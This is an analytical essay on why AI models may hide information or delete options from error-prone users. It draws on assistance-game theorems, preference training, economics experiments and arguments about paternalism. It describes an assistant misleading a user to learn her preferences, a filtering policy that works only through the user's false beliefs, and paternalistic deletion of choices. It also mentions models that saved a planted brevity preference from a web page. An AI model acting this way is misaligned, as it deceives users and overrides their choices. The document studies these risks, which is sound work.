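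If an assistant expects too few mistakes, it will usually remove too few options. The effect of this error on withholding information is less simple. An assistant that assumes β is 1.3 when it is actually 0.5 will open the summary when it should open the manual. An assistant that assumes the user never errs has no reason to prefer either page.

The assistant may also be too sure of what people want. Liu and colleagues gave the models 47 choices between groups of candies and asked which choices showed the strongest preference for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the inferences of a model that assumes near-rational choice, and at 0.97 with people's rankings, since people also assume that others choose rationally. An assistant that interprets a few clicks this way may be confident enough to remove the other options. So an assistant that overestimates the user's reliability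 will probably filter too little if she states her goal, but may filter too much if it has to infer the goal from her behavior.

### Where preference training uses the formula

Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They fit a reward function to make those judgments as likely as possible under the Boltzmann formula, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they usually set β to 1. Only the product of β and the reward affects the likelihood, so this choice mostly sets the scale of the reward, but it also treats careful and careless raters as equally reliable.

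In this kind of training, the formula describes the raters. Once the developers have a reward function, they train the assistant to give answers that score well on it. This doesn't require the assistant to predict what a user will do with an answer, so using the formula in training doesn't by itself give the assistant a reason to filter. The assistant may still learn to give short lists or leave out details if raters like such answers.

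An assistant can also acquire the incentive to filter without estimating β. If developers train it on whole conversations with simulated users and reward the final outcome, it will learn whatever filtering helps those users. If the simulated users never make mistakes, the assistant has no reason to learn to guard against mistakes. If they make more mistakes than real people do, it will learn to filter too much.

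### Choosing signals without knowing β

Economists have asked how well someone can do without knowing β at all. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) studies a sender who decides what to reveal to a Boltzmann-rational receiver, who then says yes or no. The sender always prefers a yes. If it cares only about the answer, as a seller might, it can use the best policy for a perfectly rational receiver and still get at least half of what it would get if it knew β. That policy sends the same signal in all the cases most favorable to a yes and reveals each of the others. If the sender's payoff also depends on the facts, as when a platform earns more from some videos than others, no policy guarantees any fixed fraction of that amount, even with only two possible states of the world.

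A benevolent assistant's payoff also depends on the facts, but it is sometimes higher when the user says no, so neither result applies directly. The assistant has a better guarantee for choices like the one between the flags. Hiding the stakes there can gain the user at most about 5.6%, so an assistant that always opens the manual gets her at least 94% of what the better page would, whatever her β.

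Always opening the summary guarantees the user only half of the better option's average value. Suppose the better option is worth 100 in one of every 1,000 decisions and almost nothing in the rest, or about 0.1 on average. A user with β = 1 gets about 0.1 with the manual, because she notices the one decision that matters, but only about 0.05 with the summary, because she chooses almost at random every time.

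## Ways to limit the incentive, and their costs

A developer could forbid an assistant to hide anything. The user with the two flags would lose little under this rule, because she gains so little when the assistant hides the stakes. She would lose more in other cases. For example, if the assistant had to list every version of CUDA, she would have to guess which ones work with her other software. Milder remedies are meant to preserve useful filtering, such as leaving out incompatible versions.

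### Letting the assistant and the user talk

Emmons and colleagues prove two theorems about adding free, unlimited messages to an assistance game. Theorem 4.5 shows that when the assistant can send messages to the human, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions and the human takes what she sees at face value. In the CUDA example, the assistant can show the whole list and say which versions work. In the proof, the assistant reports everything it observes. The human can then work out what it would have hidden, remove the same information from her own observations, and act as she would have without the messages.

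Theorem 5.3 assumes both players can send messages, so it also covers an assistant that interferes to learn what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only her favorite brand. By making one look like a graphics machine, the assistant can learn her stronger preference and use it when it schedules a later job for her. A wrong choice now lowers her payoff by at most 1, while getting the right machine later is worth 10. If she can tell the assistant what she prefers, it doesn't need to mislead her to find out.

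Both theorems assume that communication takes no effort and that the other player understands the messages. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text, because reading takes effort and people misunderstand what they read.

The theorems also assume that the human responds optimally, so they don't cover a Boltzmann-rational user, who can't choose to ignore detail in what she has read. In the flag example, neither player has private information to send through a channel.

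In the simulated shop, letting the assistant talk to the shopper removes its incentive to filter as a way of passing on private information, but not its incentive to filter as a guard against noise in her choices. A perfectly consistent shopper does best if the assistant tells her the two second attributes it has seen and hides nothing. A shopper with β = 1 gets only about 1.09 that way, but 1.208 if the assistant leaves her a single product.

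A second chance would help the noisy user more than a message. Suppose the assistant opens the manual, reads it along with her, and asks her to confirm whenever she types the worse flag. If her second choice is independent of her first, her error rate at a gap of 1 falls from 26.9% to 7.2%. Her expected utility is then 3.964, compared with 3.928 from the summary, and the assistant has hidden nothing. The prompt does better than the summary as long as she corrects at least 48% of her errors, but people who click through such prompts without reading them might correct fewer.

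### Detail on request

An assistant could also show the summary first and open the manual if the user asks. This seems harmless, but the flag game doesn't test it, because the user types a flag when a page appears and never decides how much to read.

The framework allows such a decision, since the human's actions can affect what she observes. The simplest extension gives her a third action after the summary, "open the manual", and values it at the expected utility she would then get with the manual. At β = 1, typing the better flag is worth 4, typing the worse one is worth 0 and opening the manual is worth 3.862. She opens it 46% of the time and gets 3.898 on average, which is between what she gets with only the summary and with only the manual. At β = 0.26, the manual would raise her expected utility from 2.955 to 3.294, but she opens it only 38% of the time and gets 3.084 on average.

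The modeled user's requests for the manual are a poor guide to whether it would help her. Whatever her β, she opens it between a third and a half of the time, because opening it is just another option in the formula, with a value close to that of typing the better flag. A real person who asks for details usually has a reason, such as knowing that a mistake would have serious consequences this time. To represent such a person, the model would need to include the time and effort reading takes, and private information about how much the details matter to her. It would also need a more realistic account of how well she foresees her own mistakes, since in the formula she predicts her later error rate exactly.

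Asking users to state a preference once is riskier than asking for every question. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five language models on 100 everyday questions that each needed a critical fact in the answer. One user, for example, has an attached garage and asks where to put a generator out of the rain. When the assistant's memory included a line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers, the share of answers missing a critical fact rose from 4–16%, depending on the model, to 12–64%. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can still include critical facts, as one model showed by keeping a safety warning in a 23-word answer.

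The stored preference might not be the user's own. Two of the five models saved a dislike of long answers and warnings as the user's preference every time they summarized a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants.

### Charging the assistant for filtering

Developers could instead subtract something from the assistant's reward each time it filters. For the two flags, the effect depends on the size of the charge:

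| Charge | Opening the summary pays if β is | Deleting the worse flag pays if β is |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.77 | any finite value |
| 0.05 | between 0.92 and 2.18 | below 2.20 |
| 0.10 | never | below 1.39 |
| 8% of her expected utility with the manual | never | below 0.49 |
| 15% of her expected utility with the manual | never | below 0.33 |

A penalty of 0.10 is enough to stop the assistant from hiding the stakes, whatever the user's β, but it doesn't stop the assistant from deleting options, which is more drastic, when β is below 1.39. A developer who wants to protect the user's options would have to set a higher penalty for deleting them.

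A fixed penalty also depends on the units of utility. If both flags were worth ten times as much and β were a tenth as large, the largest gain from the summary would be 0.86, and a penalty of 0.10 would no longer prevent the summary. A percentage penalty doesn't depend on the units, but it needs a zero point, which here is the value of the worse flag.

A penalty for hiding options can also prevent useful filtering. Suppose four versions of CUDA are available and only one works with the user's other software. She has a 25% chance of picking it from the full list and a 100% chance if the assistant hides the other three. If success is worth 1, hiding them gains 0.75. A penalty of 0.10 per hidden version totals 0.30, so filtering is still worthwhile, but a penalty of 0.30 per version totals 0.90 and outweighs the gain. If the assistant can also send messages, the penalty doesn't hurt a user who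 chooses well based on what she knows, because the assistant can show all four versions and tell her which one works.

The developer also has to decide what counts as filtering. If the penalty follows Emmons and colleagues' definition for whole policies, so that it does not apply to the shortened CUDA list, the developer would have to check that the user knows what rule the assistant follows.

They acknowledge that their definitions have gaps. An assistant may count as interfering if it doesn't tell the user which version of Linux she is running, even though she already knows. But if it can show her only the Linux version or some useful news, choosing the Linux version doesn't count, because neither signal can be produced from the other. These gaps make little difference to the theorems. They would matter more to a penalty for interference, since training might teach an assistant to exploit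 them. It might also learn to give the summary some trivial side effect, so that no other action had exactly the same effects on the world.

One way to set the penalty for filtering is to measure how much people would pay to decide for themselves. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet on either their own or a partner's answer to a quiz question. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Given what they believed about their chances, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) likewise found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefits.

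The last two rows of the table use the 8% and 15% figures. These figures fit deletion better than withholding. Participants paid to keep a decision that would otherwise have depended on someone else, while a user who gets the summary still types the flag herself.

A charge can also guard against the assistant's own errors. Suppose it thinks the user's β is either 1.3 or 0.26. Opening the summary instead of the manual gains her 0.086 if β is 1.3 and loses her 0.339 if β is 0.26, so the assistant should open the manual if the chance that β is 0.26 is above about 20%. An assistant that took this uncertainty into account would do so without a charge, so the charge is useful mainly for an overconfident one.

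### Telling users, and letting them override

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell users when they are interfering and let users override the interference. They mention this briefly but don't analyze it, though some of their other results are relevant to whether it would work.

This behavior is called interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs. If the policy is fixed, she treats the assistant as part of her environment and applies Bayes' rule as usual (Proposition 2.2). If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know how the policy changes (Proposition 2.3). She can keep calibrated beliefs without knowing the policy if her guess about it is well calibrated.

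Always opening the summary leaves the user's beliefs calibrated, and telling her the policy changes nothing.

Now suppose the assistant can read the manual in advance, and shows it to her when 7 is at stake but gives her the summary when only 1 is. If she doesn't know about this policy, she still expects 4 when she sees the summary, and gets 3.988 on average, more than with either page alone. Disclosing the policy would remove this gain, because she could infer from the summary that only 1 is at stake, and she would get 3.862, the same as with the manual alone. The gain depends entirely on her having a false belief, and most people would call that deception.

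It matters a great deal whether users know the assistant's filtering policy, and a general warning doesn't seem to be enough. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, asked 186 students to guess whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. The computer drew five balls at a time and showed every red one, but only a tenth of the blue ones. The three percentages were equally likely, so students should have guessed 60% about a third of the time. Those who knew the exact rule did so 31% of the time. Those who knew only that some draws were missing did so 53% of the time, about as often as those with no warning (57%). They were also just as confident as the students who knew the rule.

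Even telling people the exact filtering rule may not help if the task is harder. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated an average from several numbers after a computer had hidden some of those that contradicted their first guess. They had to answer questions about the rule correctly before they could start, yet many just averaged the numbers on the screen. A reminder to think about the missing numbers reduced this neglect by about half. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many people aren't suspicious enough of what a sender leaves out unless they get repeated feedback. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of similar neglect in an investment game.

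A traveler who sees three of forty flights might assume that the other thirty-seven are much the same, even if the assistant notes that it shortened the list. A note such as "I left out flights with two or more stops" would probably work better, especially beside the list. But a language model may have no rule it could state so briefly.

Disclosing an omission also doesn't supply the missing information. Cahyono told the models to say in one line if they had left out details, and to include anything that could change the user's decision. The share of answers that omitted a critical fact without saying so fell to between 2% and 8%. But the share that omitted a critical fact at all fell only from 68% to 58% for the model that omitted the most, and didn't fall for another. Having the model list the essential points before it looked at the user's profile restored more of them in four of the five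 models.

An override lets the user recover the missing material, but she decides when to use it with the same noise as in her other choices. For the two flags, the override is the "open the manual" action again, which at β = 1 leaves her 0.030 worse off than the summary alone. An override for removed options could do more harm, since people labeling images did better when they couldn't go outside the shortlist.

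### The dispute over paternalism

Emmons and colleagues' assistant interferes only to serve goals that the user already has. Some people will see this as ordinary help, but others will object that the user has a right to make her own decisions, including bad ones.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, discuss a man who means to take an uptown train but, distracted by conversation, steps onto a downtown one. His friend pulls him off. London and Heidari consider this justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were paying attention, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does him no more harm than the mistake would. If any of these conditions fails, the paternalism is unjustified.

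By this standard, the summary is hard to defend, because the user with the manual already knows which flag is better and the assistant has time to talk to her. Deleting the worse flag is hard to defend for the same reasons. A prompt that asks her to confirm is easier to defend because it leaves the decision to her.

London and Heidari also use a different test for deception, under which it is deceptive to shape what someone knows so that she chooses what you prefer instead of what she prefers. A travel assistant that hides night trains on the assumption that a traveller ought to sleep could fail this test even if her beliefs about the trains stay calibrated. The summary passes because it steers its reader towards the flag she wants.

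Some people would accept withholding information but not removing options. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a nudge as something that changes behavior without changing the choices objectively available. It calls this approach "liberal paternalism" because it leaves people free to choose but relies on a view of what they should choose. Hiding the stakes would count as a nudge, but deleting a flag wouldn't, because it removes a choice. However, the noisiest users, who make the most mistakes, gain only from deletion, so a rule that allowed only nudges would help them least.

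Defenders of filtering can rightly point out that an assistant has to show something, and that no page or ordering is neutral. But of the manual and the summary, only opening the summary depends on a prediction that the user will choose badly. Someone who objects to being managed objects to that prediction, even if it is accurate.

The reward could include the user's autonomy. If she loses 0.3 whenever the assistant removes an option, the assistant should delete the worse flag only if her β is below about 0.49. The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty, but here the 0.3 is a real loss to her, which the assistant could try to learn. The less a user minds losing options, the more the assistant would help by filtering, and it would remove nothing for a user who minds a lot.

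London and Heidari reject the assumption behind this, that everything in a person's life fits on one scale and can be traded against everything else. That might matter in the example, because with autonomy worth 0.3, the assistant still takes the choice away from the users it considers least capable. If people have a right to choose badly, that right must also cover those who usually do.

Their alternative keeps a person's values separate. For every plan that she could reasonably consider best, she must still have a plan available after the interaction that is at least as good by each of her values. An assistant could therefore hide a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another. But if she cares about both time and money, it would have to keep the fastest flight and the cheapest, however often she picks the wrong one. This protects her ability to choose between goals more than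 her ability to choose in general. If the flags differ only in how well the command runs, deleting the worse one does not break the rule, although it may still be unjustified paternalism. The rule also prevents some gains that some users would want, however large those gains are.

In some of these cases, the user's consent makes the filter acceptable. London and Heidari accept software that stops someone from sending messages while drunk, because she installs it herself to prevent behavior she expects, and it restricts her only briefly. A user who knows that she mistypes commands late at night could ask her assistant to block the worse flag until morning. But most users will never set up such a filter, so someone else will choose the default for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define what is good for a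 person, and leaves the question open.
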